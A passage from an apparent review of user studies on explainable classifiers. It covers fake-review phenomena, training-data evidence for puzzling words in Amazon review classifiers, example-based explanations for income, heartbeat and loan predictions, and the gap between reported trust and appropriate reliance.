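The scores may also reflect the length and wording of a review, not just the phenomena. The formula multiplies one probability per word, so longer reviews and reviews with unusual wording get much lower values, whatever the instruction. If crowdworkers wrote shorter or more conventional reviews than travelers did, the nine scores could reflect this difference in any city. Repeating the test with nine irrelevant instructions, such as "write a review that mentions the weather", would show how much of the gain comes from the phenomena.

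The evidence for "Chicago" is more direct. Qu and colleagues trained another logistic regression on the reviews from the three other cities and found the city names among its strongest signs of a fake. This confirmed a specific prediction that could have failed, so the habit of naming places is the best supported of the nine phenomena.

### How people used the phenomena

Qu and colleagues also ran a crowdsourced study with 220 participants. Those who received the phenomena were significantly better at detecting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words.

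A smaller lab study looked at how people reason with them. Eight participants from the researchers' institution judged four genuine and four fake Chicago reviews, each shown with a logistic regression's prediction. They knew the predictions could be wrong. In one phase the interface highlighted predictive words, and in the other it also gave the phenomenon behind each word. With highlights alone, all eight were confused. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". Some ignored the highlights and others made up reasons for them, much as the students in Lai and colleagues' study had done. With the phenomena, all eight began talking about patterns in the writing and not just single words.

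Seven of the eight participants accepted some phenomena and rejected others, depending on whether these agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews. One, for instance, accepted that extreme superlatives are suspicious but disagreed with other patterns. This shows that participants did not accept the explanations uncritically. Qu and colleagues also take it as a sign of "calibrated trust", but trust is calibrated only if people rely on a model more when it is right, which the interviews cannot establish. Agreement with one's own ideas is also a doubtful standard for this task, because people who rely on those ideas do no better than chance.

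### Does better classification make a reason true?

The proposed reason for "Chicago" is that fake reviews in this collection name the hotel and the city more often, that this habit gives "Chicago" its coefficient, and that the writers do it to reinforce the hotel's brand. Better classification is evidence for the first claim, weaker evidence for the second, and no evidence for the third. Crowdworkers may simply have repeated a name from their instructions, in which case the classifier would have done just as well.

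The main test also doesn't provide evidence for any single phenomenon, because the models received all nine at once. A few of them could have produced the whole improvement. Qu and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to know whether language models could find real phenomena at all. Leaving out one phenomenon at a time would be a simple next step.

That step seems worthwhile because some of the proposed explanations could have gone either way. "Michigan" and "millennium" are both names one might expect in a review of a Chicago hotel, yet one supposedly shows a real guest's knowledge of the area and the other a faker's fondness for prominent names. "Bathroom" and "breakfast" count as specific features, while "towels" and "food" count as amenities without detail. "Seemed" is a hedge, but it is grouped under the same phenomenon as "definitely". Psychology could support either explanation,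 since *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists both hedges such as "possibly" and emphatic words such as "definitely" among the cues that researchers associate with lying. A useful control would be to swap the labels on the 30 words and ask the language models again. If the new reasons sounded just as good, only the tests on data, and not plausibility, could support an explanation.

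It is also uncertain whether the phenomena concern deception. In the Chicago collection, travelers wrote the genuine reviews and crowdworkers wrote the fake ones, so any difference between the two groups, or between their tasks, will predict the label. The reviews from the other cities are divided the same way, so the transfer test cannot separate the effects of lying from the effects of how researchers collected the texts.

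Velutharambath and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants argued in favor of a statement and reported whether they believed it, and an argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. The usual cues barely correlated with deception, and classifiers that did well on older datasets performed close to chance. In other English datasets, some cues weakly predicted deception, but these cues differed between datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that artifacts probably explain much of the earlier success. Their result makes it risky to teach people these phenomena as general signs of lying. It doesn't refute the account of "Chicago", though, because arguing for a view one rejects takes less invention than describing a hotel stay that never happened.

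A concordance could easily settle part of the question about "Chicago". Someone could list every occurrence of the word in the 1,600 reviews, delete those that are part of a hotel's name, and retrain the classifier. If the coefficient shrank to nothing, the habit of writing out the hotel's name would account for it in this collection. If the coefficient stayed as large as before, that explanation would be wrong, even if it helped a language model classify reviews. Finding out why the crowdworkers wrote that way would still require asking them, or giving new crowdworkers instructions that leave the name out.

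## What did the main experiment on these three kinds of evidence find?

Qu and colleagues tested label distributions, examples and contextual patterns by giving 300 people puzzling words from Amazon reviews and varying the evidence shown with the words. People who saw only a word's label distribution were better at telling which label the word predicts, but they were not significantly better at giving reasons and did not trust the classifier significantly more. People who saw the distribution along with examples or patterns did best overall. However, people could improve some of their scores by reading an answer off the screen, so it is harder to say whether this group understood the classifier better.

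### Were the words really puzzling?

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All spoke English, lived in the US, the UK or Canada, and had shopped online and written reviews. Their average age was 35, and 61% were women. Their experience probably helped them, since anyone who has written reviews knows something about how customers complain. A patient trying to understand a hospital's risk model would have less relevant experience.

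The words came from five product categories: car products, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. Each category had 60 participants. All five classifiers had an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 test reviews, so the puzzling words came from classifiers that worked well.

The experiment began with a check on BART, the language model that estimated how a word would strike people. Each participant looked at ten words and said, going by intuition alone, whether each would convey positive or negative sentiment in reviews of that kind of product. They could also answer "not sure". Five people judged each word, and Qu and colleagues combined their answers into a score:

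(number of "positive" answers + 0.5 × number of "not sure" answers) / 5.

A word with three "positive" answers, one "not sure" and one "negative" gets 0.7. Across 600 words, the correlation between these scores and BART's estimates was 0.91, as mentioned earlier. That is high for scores based on five people, where one person switching from "negative" to "positive" changes a word's score by 0.2. However, Qu and colleagues sampled words from the whole range of BART's estimates, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. BART and people could agree closely about "great" and "terrible" but much less about words with no clear leaning.

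The main phase used 200 new words, 40 from each category. Half had strongly positive coefficients and half had strongly negative ones. Some were paradoxes such as "problems", and the others had no clear leaning.

Fifty participants judged these words without any evidence and picked the right label 50% of the time. Qu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the words were unintuitive. But people should do worse than chance on words they find paradoxical, because their intuition points to the wrong label. If half the words were paradoxes and people got only 20% of those right, they would have needed 80% on the rest to reach 50% overall, even though those words were supposed to have no clear leaning. So either clear paradoxes were a small part of the sample, or many participants thought of phrases like "no problems" without help. The paper does not report results separately for the two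 kinds of words, so the tools may have helped mostly with words that had no clear leaning.

### What each group saw

Qu and colleagues assigned participants at random to six groups of 50.

| Group | Evidence about each word |
|---|---|
| No tools | None |
| Examples | 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contain the word |
| Patterns | Up to five phrases for each label, with three sample reviews for each phrase |
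| Distribution | A pie chart of the labels of the training reviews that contain the word |
| Examples and distribution | Both, plus the number of positive and negative reviews that contain the word |
| Patterns and distribution | Both, plus the number of reviews for each phrase |

Each participant judged four words, two for each label. Six people, one from each group, judged each set of four, so all six groups worked on the same 200 words. This makes the comparison fair, because no group had easier words. But each word got only one answer from each group, so the results can't show which words a tool helped with.

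The groups overlapped in the evidence they had. People in the patterns group could also read up to 15 sample reviews for each label, so those who had both the patterns and the pie chart had access to some of all three kinds of evidence. No group saw the phrases, the chart and the full set of 50 reviews together. The combined groups also had counts that the single-tool groups did not, which could explain some of the combined groups' advantage. People in the combined groups saw the reviews or phrases first and had to switch views to see the pie chart.

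For each word, participants did the following:

1. They judged the word's sentiment on a slider that ran from very negative to very positive. It had no midpoint, so everyone had to choose a side.
2. They listed scenarios in which a reviewer might use the word to convey that sentiment. These could be phrases, sentences or explanations.
3. They rated their confidence in these answers from 1 to 5.
4. They said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence of the sentiment they had chosen.
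5. They rated their confidence in that answer too.

After the fourth word, they saw their own judgments next to the classifier's, and then filled in a questionnaire about the system.

### How the answers were scored

The experiment had three measures of understanding, which are easiest to follow under short names.

The sentiment score is the share of words for which people chose the label that matched the sign of the classifier's coefficient.

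The acceptance score is the share of words for which participants chose that label and also said an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Qu and colleagues included only words that the classifier needed for its usual accuracy, so the right answer to the question about evidence was always "yes", though participants did not know this.

The reasons score is the share of listed scenarios that were valid. A scenario was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word, and fit the sentiment the participant had chosen.

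Judging whether a scenario is valid takes some interpretation. Three of the researchers tried out their rules on 30 lists and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, which they call moderate agreement (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then judged the remaining lists alone, so the reasons score depends a good deal on one person's judgment.

Participants listed 3,447 scenarios, about three per word, and 88% were examples of the word in use. Another 10% described what the word means or how people usually use it, as in "heavy means sturdy". A few drew on grammar. One participant noticed that "lasted" is in the past tense, which implies the product has stopped working.

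Only 56 scenarios, fewer than 2%, considered why a reviewer would mention something. One participant wrote that people are more likely to complain about "something as small as a seal". The explanation of "fit" is also of this kind, since it depends on what satisfied customers leave out. The instructions allowed such reasons, but listing a phrase was quicker and counted just as much.

### Which evidence raised the scores?

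The group with no tools had a sentiment score of 50% and an acceptance score of 25%, which is what coin flips would give. The paper charts the other groups' averages but does not give the exact numbers or effect sizes, so the table shows only whether each group scored significantly higher than the group with no tools.

| Group | Sentiment score | Acceptance score | Reasons score |
|---|---|---|---|
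| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups with a pie chart had higher sentiment and acceptance scores, as expected, since the larger slice nearly always shows the correct label. The patterns group's sentiment score also rose, which is more interesting because that group had no chart. Perhaps a phrase like "no more problems" reminded people of a common use they had overlooked. The number of phrases may also have hinted at the correct label. The interface showed up to five for each label, so a word with five positive phrases and two negative ones would look positive before anyone read them.

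Reading 50 example reviews did not make people significantly better at choosing the label, but it raised their acceptance score, which requires the correct label. They probably said "yes" more often. With no tools, people chose the right label for half the words and accepted half of those, which gives a score of 25%. If examples left the first figure at 50% and raised the second to 70%, the score would be 35%. In that case, people may also have become more willing to accept words for which they had chosen the wrong label. For example, someone could become convinced that the classifier should treat "problems" as strong evidence of a negative review, when it does the opposite. Such answers count as errors in the acceptance score, but the score doesn't show how common they were.

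Patterns with the distribution were the only evidence that raised all three scores, so they are the most sensible choice for a similar classifier. It's less clear that they are better than examples with the distribution, which did not significantly raise the reasons score. Qu and colleagues conclude that grouping reviews by phrase works better than listing them, but they compared each group only with the group that had no tools. If a score had to rise by 10 percentage points to count as significant, for example, a rise of 11 points would count and a rise of 9 would not, even though the two groups differed by only 2 points.

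Each group gave 200 sentiment judgments, so a difference between two groups scoring around 50% is significant only if it is at least roughly 10 points. The threshold is higher if some people were generally better at the task than others, because four answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of four people. Qu and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical models. The experiment was large enough to detect big effects but too small to rank tools that work about equally well.

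The number of tests is another reason not to read much into single cells of the table. The experiment had 19 measures, counting the questionnaire, and compared five groups with the baseline on each, which makes 95 comparisons. If none of the tools had an effect, about five of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level, and the paper mentions no correction for this. Chance is a poor explanation for the higher sentiment and acceptance scores in all three groups with a pie chart, but it could more easily explain why examples raised the reasons score when shown alone and not when shown with the distribution.

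That exception may also have a real cause. People with only examples spent significantly longer on the whole task than people with no tools, while people who also had the distribution did not. People with both may have read fewer reviews once the chart had given them the label, and so had less material for their reasons. The paper does not report how long people spent on each view, which would help settle the question.

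### Confidence, trust and effort

None of the tools made people significantly more confident in their answers. Average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group, including those that were right more often. Perhaps people didn't realize they had improved, or perhaps good evidence for both labels left them hesitant. An average can't show whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which is what matters if they have to decide when to trust their own judgment.

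The slider ratings also indicate how sure people were. In every group, people chose an end of the slider for at most a quarter of the words. They chose an end significantly less often with examples alone or patterns alone than with no tools. Pie charts made these extreme ratings more likely. An extreme rating would be reasonable for a word with a 95% share but not for one with 55%, and the paper does not compare the ratings with the shares.

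The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the AI system's judgments, understood the judgments and explanations, found the tools helpful, and trusted the system to predict sentiment effectively. Ten more questions measured how easy the system was to use. Both combined groups gave significantly higher ratings on all of these than the group with no tools. Showing the distribution alone didn't significantly improve any of the ratings, even though it had made people's answers more accurate. Qu and colleagues conclude that a chart can persuade people of the right answer without seeming understandable, helpful or trustworthy to them.

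Their reading is plausible, but participants gave their ratings just after seeing their judgments compared with the classifier's. Those with no tools had learned that the system disagreed with them on about two words out of four, while those in the combined groups had usually seen more agreement. People may well give higher ratings to a system that agrees with them. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the distribution group also agreed with the classifier more often than the group with no tools, and its ratings did not rise significantly. Asking about trust before revealing the classifier's judgments would have separated the two effects.

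The group with no tools also rated helpfulness, and it isn't obvious what those participants were rating. A comparison between only the groups that had tools would be easier to interpret.

The experiment measured trust with a single question about a system whose predictions participants never saw. They judged four words, not reviews, and never had a chance to follow or overrule the classifier. A higher trust rating therefore means that they thought better of the system, not that they would rely on it more or at the right times.

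Qu and colleagues also asked six standard questions about workload, covering matters such as effort and frustration. No group's answers differed significantly from those of the group with no tools, and they conclude that the tools improved performance without increasing workload. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest increase. Every group except the one with only a pie chart spent significantly longer judging sentiment than the group with no tools. Over all the questions, only the group with examples alone took significantly longer. People who had patterns may have made up the time when they listed scenarios, because suitable phrases were already on the screen.

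### Does a high score mean understanding?

The sentiment score measures agreement with the model, which is worth knowing, but the pie chart displays the answer. A participant who always moved the slider toward the larger slice would match the model on every word except the few, if any, whose label distribution and coefficient point in opposite directions. Participants could therefore score well by reading the chart and trusting it, without knowing why happy customers write "problems".

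In most real uses, people would not need the chart to learn a word's direction, because a list of important features already shows it. In the experiment, participants did not learn the direction until they had judged all four words. The group with no tools therefore knew less than someone looking at an ordinary feature importance list, and the tools helped in part by supplying the missing information. In a test closer to real use, researchers would tell every group that "problems" counts toward a positive review and ask only for the reason. The label distribution might then add very little.

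The acceptance score can't show whether participants could tell good evidence from bad or had just become more agreeable, because the right answer to the question about evidence was "yes" for all 200 words. Someone who always said "yes" would score 50% by flipping a coin to choose labels, twice the score of the group with no tools, and nearly 100% by following the larger slice. The experiment would have needed to include some words that a classifier should not rely on, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data, to see whether participants rejected them.

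The reasons score comes closest to measuring whether people know why a word is predictive. But a scenario only had to fit the label the participant had chosen, even if that label was wrong. A participant who decided that "problems" is negative and wrote "I had problems with it from day one" would have given a valid scenario. Participants could therefore score high while completely misunderstanding the classifier. Those with no tools could also do well by thinking of ordinary uses of a word, which most people can do.

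Participants may also have copied their reasons from the evidence. The patterns were short phrases that contained the word and fitted a label, which is nearly the definition of a valid scenario. A participant who saw "5 minutes to install" and typed it into the box met all the criteria, as did one who copied a sentence from a review. The distribution group had nothing to copy, which might partly explain its lower reasons scores. One could test this by removing the evidence from the screen before asking for reasons, or by asking again a day later.

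Even a participant with good reasons of their own could misunderstand the model. Someone who has learned from the patterns why "minutes" is positive in reviews of car products would probably expect it to count toward a negative prediction in "broke within minutes", but its coefficient is the same in every context. The patterns would have helped this person understand the reviews while encouraging a false belief about the classifier. None of the three scores would detect this mistake, but asking a few questions about new reviews would.

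Qu and colleagues warn that the label distribution made people more likely to accept a word as strong evidence, without making them significantly more likely to list valid reasons. Showing only numbers, they write, may lead people to "superficially accept" that a model is doing the right thing. Three participants gave the distribution itself as their reason, as in "I see zipper is associated with negative reviews more". Others may also have relied on the distribution but written down a phrase as their reason.

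Their remedy is to show text as well as numbers. The results support this, at least for patterns, as far as the reasons score can be trusted. But text can also lead people to accept a word superficially, particularly when an algorithm has selected the phrases because they sound convincing. The experiment only used words that people should accept, so it provides no evidence about how often patterns would persuade them to accept a word they should reject.

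### Which comparisons are missing?

Qu and colleagues contrast their tools with methods that measure interactions between pairs of words, and write that their results "confirm the efficacy" of going back to the training data. The experiment supports the claim that evidence from the training data is better than none, but it doesn't show that this evidence is better than interactions, because no group was shown interactions and these additive classifiers had essentially none. A useful comparison would need a model that reads words in context, and participants who explain the same predictions with one kind of evidence or the other.

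Qu and colleagues also picked out the puzzling words in advance and asked participants to think about each one. Someone using a classifier at work would first have to notice that a word is odd and then care enough to look into it. The researchers suggest that future interfaces could highlight such words and let people explore them out of curiosity. BART's estimates could help by flagging words whose direction is likely to surprise people, without anyone having to rate the whole vocabulary.

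They name two further limits. The task was to classify sentiment, which most shoppers can judge for themselves, and the classifiers were logistic regressions on single words. They expect that tasks such as detecting deception, toxicity or sarcasm may need new tools, because the links between words and labels are subtler there.

The same three researchers studied deception in a follow-up, *Understanding the Effects of Explaining Predictive but Unintuitive Features in Human-XAI Interaction* (2025). Qu and colleagues report that in this crowdsourced study, mentioned earlier, explanations of writing habits helped people detect fake reviews more than the predictive words alone did.

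That outcome avoids one of the main problems with the experiment on Amazon reviews. A review is genuine or fake regardless of what a classifier predicts, so participants couldn't score well just by agreeing with the model. They also had to apply what they had learned without the model's help. But the explanations were habits proposed by language models, so the result is evidence that people can use a stated reason. It doesn't show whether a pie chart, a set of reviews or a list of phrases would have helped them as much.

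## Do training examples help people understand and judge other models?

Researchers have also shown training examples to people who were guessing incomes, classifying heartbeats or deciding on loans. The examples helped people avoid a model's mistakes in some of these experiments and made no measurable difference in others.

Most of this work uses examples to explain a single prediction, whereas the experiment on Amazon reviews used them to explain features. To explain a prediction, the system retrieves training cases that resemble the new case, and researchers count how often people decide the new case correctly. An example that explains a feature has to contain that feature, and researchers test whether people learn why the feature predicts the label. Someone who sees three similar loan applicants may make a better decision without learning why the model gives so much weight to a credit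 score. Good results with explaining predictions are therefore only indirect evidence that examples can explain features.

### Similar people or important features?

In the 26-person study described earlier, Chen and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of explanation. Half the participants used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

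Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 with the model's predictions while thinking aloud. For eight cases they also saw feature importance from LIME, as a bar chart or as colored words. For the other eight they saw the two nearest neighbors in the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right about only 10 of the 16 (62.5%), which gave people many mistakes to catch.

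| Task | Alone | With feature importance | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they had alone and better than the model. They also did better than they would have by copying a neighbor's true answer, which would have been right 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory because the sample was small.

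Their paper also breaks the decisions down by whether the model was right. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives these shares of correct decisions:

| | Alone | With feature importance | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Model wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

When the model was right, people did equally well with either kind of explanation, and better than they had alone. When it was wrong, feature importance cut people's accuracy in half, while people with examples did about as well as they had alone. So the examples did not make people better at spotting the model's mistakes.

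The study had no condition in which people saw predictions without any explanation, so it can't show whether the examples protected people from bad predictions or the feature importance made bad predictions more persuasive. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that found the second effect.

### How people use the examples

The recordings suggest some reasons for the difference. Participants often formed their own view of a case, and examples let them do so. They could read the biography first, then look at the neighboring examples or ignore them. Feature importance was shown as colored words in the biography itself, and one participant complained that these made people "think less". So some of the disadvantage of feature importance may come from its layout.

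When participants did look at the neighbors, they checked whether they were good matches. One rejected a neighbor because the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree can matter at that age. Others drew inferences from the differences, for instance that someone who resembles a high earner but works longer hours probably earns a lot too.

Sometimes people learned what to look for. In one case the model predicted "teacher", but a participant noticed that the biography and both of its neighbors mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Both neighbors were professors, and the participant correctly rejected the prediction.

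Feature importance was harder to judge because participants had to decide whether a weight was the right size, and few people have any intuition about that. A few participants answered correctly on their own and saw that the model agreed, but then switched to a wrong answer, mainly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation, such as the precise weight of a feature.

The neighbors also showed people whether the model had been right about similar cases. If it had been wrong about both of the most similar people, it might well be wrong again. The model had been wrong about both in 23 of the 78 decisions in which people had examples and the model was wrong, and this never happened when the model was right. People answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), close to the 21% they managed with feature importance.

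Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from cases in which the neighbors revealed the model's mistakes. These cases may have been easier in other ways, and the numbers are small. Still, a plain sentence such as "the model was wrong about the two most similar people" might have helped nearly as much as the examples, though the study didn't test this.

This would also explain why the five participants who did worst alone, with 43.8% correct, reached 70.0% with examples but only 52.5% with feature importance. That result would seem odd if examples worked by drawing on what people already know. Low scorers tend to improve on a second try by chance, but that applies equally to both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that people who know little about a subject can rely only on the track record, and reading it takes no knowledge of salaries. With eight decisions per person,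 though, the difference is only seven correct answers out of 40 (28 against 21).

### Physicians and a heartbeat classifier

Experts can do more with the examples themselves. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested 11 physicians and three medical students on a neural network that sorts heartbeats into four types, one normal and three irregular. Each heartbeat appeared as a line from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

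The participants used three versions of the interface. One displayed the predicted type, its probability and the parts of the line that LIME rated most important. Another retrieved the 50 training heartbeats closest to the new one in the network's representation. It showed a bar chart of their types and a row of dots in order of similarity, and overlaid the selected heartbeats so that differences stood out. The prediction was the most common type among the 50, as in the wrapper boxes described earlier. The third version added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the new heartbeat and see how its neighbors changed.

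For each version, participants thought aloud about 12 heartbeats, four of which the model got wrong. Suresh and colleagues recorded how often they agreed with the prediction:

| Prediction | Feature importance | Neighbors | Neighbors and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown feature importance, participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than correct ones. Seven of the 14 leaned toward the right answer at some point and then talked themselves out of it. One physician began to say that a heartbeat was not normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree.

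When shown neighbors, participants more often hesitated to accept the wrong prediction. They did not always reject it, and many wanted more information about the patient before deciding. That is sensible in a hospital but would not count as correct in most experiments. The paper reports no significance test, and agreement varied a lot between participants.

The neighbors let physicians apply medical concepts that the model had no labels for. In one case, most of the neighbors were normal, but a participant saw that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and that the new heartbeat did not. The other neighbors, which were of an irregular type, also lacked it. The participant correctly overruled the model. Highlighting a stretch of the line was much less informative to physicians. One asked whether the model was using its height or its width.

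Ten participants used the editor to test ideas of this kind. One suspected that the model had called a heartbeat irregular because it was narrow, so they stretched it and saw that its neighbors became mostly normal. This comes closer to explaining a feature than anything else in the study because it links a property of the input to a change in the output, but it doesn't explain how the training data produced that response. The editor also didn't reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further. The medical students often said they didn't know enough to think of something to test.

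Suresh and colleagues can't tell which part of the display made the difference. The bar chart, which shows the label distribution of the neighbors, may have conveyed uncertainty better than the probability did in the version with feature importance. Testing the bar chart without the heartbeats would separate its effect from theirs.

### Neighbors that make no sense

The same physicians were sometimes confused by the neighboring training examples. "I think they're normal," one said of heartbeats labeled irregular. "I don't know what to make of this." The people who labeled the data had seen the heartbeats before and after each one, but the model had not, so two nearly identical lines could have different labels. One participant guessed that this was the reason. Feature importance would not have revealed the problem, but a physician treating a patient may not have time to work it out.

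A shortage of training data caused other confusing matches. One type of irregular heartbeat made up only 2.7% of the training examples, so the network often retrieved poor matches for it. The network classified 70.5% of these heartbeats correctly, compared with 99.6% of normal ones. Participants did not think of the training data as a possible cause, but they understood once the researchers explained it. Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users how the training data is distributed, which here would mean giving the number of examples of each type.

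Surprising examples can also make a system look worse. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to guess what people are drawing. When the network failed, some users saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw. Others saw comparative examples, which set their drawing beside similar drawings of other things. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a page of design advice, illustrates the first kind of example with avocado drawings used to train the system.

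Users who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always have this effect, and Cai and colleagues suggest that they sometimes exposed the network's limits and surprised people. Knowing a model's limits helps people decide when to rely on it, so comparative examples could be the better explanation. The study measured how well people felt they understood the network. Measuring their actual understanding would require a further test, such as asking them to predict the network's next guess.

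Microsoft's advice on such explanations lists two common pitfalls: using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users, and showing too few or too many examples. The second pitfall is worse when the examples are long. Two census profiles fit in a small table, and 50 heartbeats can be overlaid on one graph, but 50 reviews can't be overlaid. In the nine-person search for planted artifacts described earlier, most participants who had only long influential reviews to read soon gave up.

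### A larger experiment finds no benefit

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested examples on many more people. They asked 288 online participants to accept or reject loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. On average, participants reported little experience with approving loans. Each person practiced on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the model was a random forest that was right in 62.5% of the cases.

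There were six groups of about 48 people. One had no AI, and one had the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four had all of this plus one kind of explanation:

- three nearest neighbors from the training data, with differences from the applicant highlighted;
- a bar chart of feature importance;
- an if-then rule that described when the AI makes this prediction;
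- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have led the AI to decide differently.

Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people followed the AI, or on how hard they found the task. Feature importance (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closer to a significant improvement in accuracy, but both missed the cutoff of 0.01 that Cau and Spano set to allow for multiple tests. Comparisons between the groups found no significant differences either, so the experiment doesn't show that examples are worse than feature importance. With 48 people per group, it could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

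The counterfactuals looked almost the same on screen as the neighbors. In a follow-up analysis, people shown counterfactuals were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, although they rated these explanations as harder to understand than feature importance. Three rows of similar applicants may be more useful when they show what would have changed the decision.

One likely reason for the different result is that participants did not see the neighbors' true outcomes. Cau and Spano describe showing the AI's prediction for each neighbor but do not mention showing what actually happened. Without that information, participants could not discover that the AI had been wrong about similar people. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples but used only ones that the model had classified correctly.

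The groups in the loan experiment also saw the AI's stated confidence, another guide to its reliability. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people followed a prediction. Neighbors may add little when people already use stated confidence, even when that confidence is misleading, as it was for two of the three wrong predictions in the main session.

Showing neighbors without a track record could do harm. Cau and Spano cite an earlier experiment on stock trading in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature importance or rules. Several similar cases with the same prediction can look like independent confirmation, although one model made all the predictions. Something similar may have happened in the study of incomes and professions, where participants went wrong in 24 of 33 decisions when the model was wrong about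 a person but right about both neighbors.

Participants' attention also differed. Chen and colleagues had people think aloud on a call, and a researcher prompted them if they fell silent. In the online experiments of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail. These explanations all showed feature importance, which people can take in at a glance when it appears as colored highlights. Comparing an applicant with three others on eleven attributes takes longer, so hurried users may well skip examples too.

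The evidence for examples is therefore strongest when a researcher is watching, the examples are short, and people can see whether the model was right about them. The benefit did not appear in the loan experiment, which is closer to how many people would use such a system.

### From predictions to features

None of these experiments retrieved examples for containing a puzzling feature. Some participants still noticed features in the neighbors, such as mentions of art venues, but nobody checked whether the model used them. Mentions of art venues might be typical of professors in that collection but have had no effect on the prediction.

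*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), an older study of a text classifier, did measure whether people understood how a model uses its features. Its interface for sorting messages into folders, called EluciDebug, showed how much each word counted toward each folder and how the number of messages in each folder affected the prediction. Folder size corresponds to the base rate, which the physicians lacked for rare heartbeats. Users could also change a word's weight if they disagreed with it.

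Kulesza and colleagues tested people's mental models of how the classifier made its predictions. People who used EluciDebug scored 52% higher than people who used a version without explanations, and they corrected the classifier's mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Some of that advantage may have come from being able to change the weights and see what happened. The interface explained how the classifier used a word, but not why the word had become predictive. Someone puzzled by a positive weight on "problems" could have removed it, perhaps making the classifier worse.

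Research that also explains the data is less common. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most surveys of the field focus on explaining predictions and only a few cover explanations of data. The experiment on Amazon reviews is the most direct test described here of using examples to explain a feature, and examples alone gave mixed results.

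Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues suggested improvements to the explanations. One wanted the system to highlight keywords in the examples, much as training-feature attribution does. Another asked to see "the influence of the attributes on the entire data set", which a coefficient and a label distribution roughly provide for a single word. Both suggestions would connect the retrieved cases to particular features. An experiment could then test whether people learn how the model uses a feature, as well as whether to accept one prediction.

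## When training data raises trust, is the trust deserved?

In the experiment on Amazon reviews, people who saw a word's label distribution together with reviews or phrases reported more trust in the classifier, but they never had to act on its predictions. Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system. Willingness to use the system shows in their behavior, such as how often they follow its predictions. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

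In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies of explanations and described the effects on trust as mixed. They divide measures of trust into questionnaire answers and observed behavior, such as how often people agree with the model. Neither kind of measure can establish whether the trust was deserved. For example, someone who accepts every prediction agrees with the model 100% of the time, however bad the model is.

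Suppose that a person decides whether to follow 100 predictions, 70 of which are right, first without training examples and then with them (the numbers are invented):

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Predictions followed | 58 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right predictions followed | 49 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
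| Appropriate decisions | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

Reported trust and willingness rise, while appropriate reliance falls. With examples, the person follows 90% of the predictions, right or wrong, and would do slightly better by following all of them.

The outcome also depends on how accurate the model is. If 90 of the 100 predictions were right and the person followed the same percentages of right and wrong ones, appropriate decisions would rise from 70 to 82. Indiscriminate trust does little harm when a model is nearly always right. To show whether an explanation makes people more discerning, researchers therefore have to report separately how often people follow right and wrong predictions.

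### Examples that improved decisions

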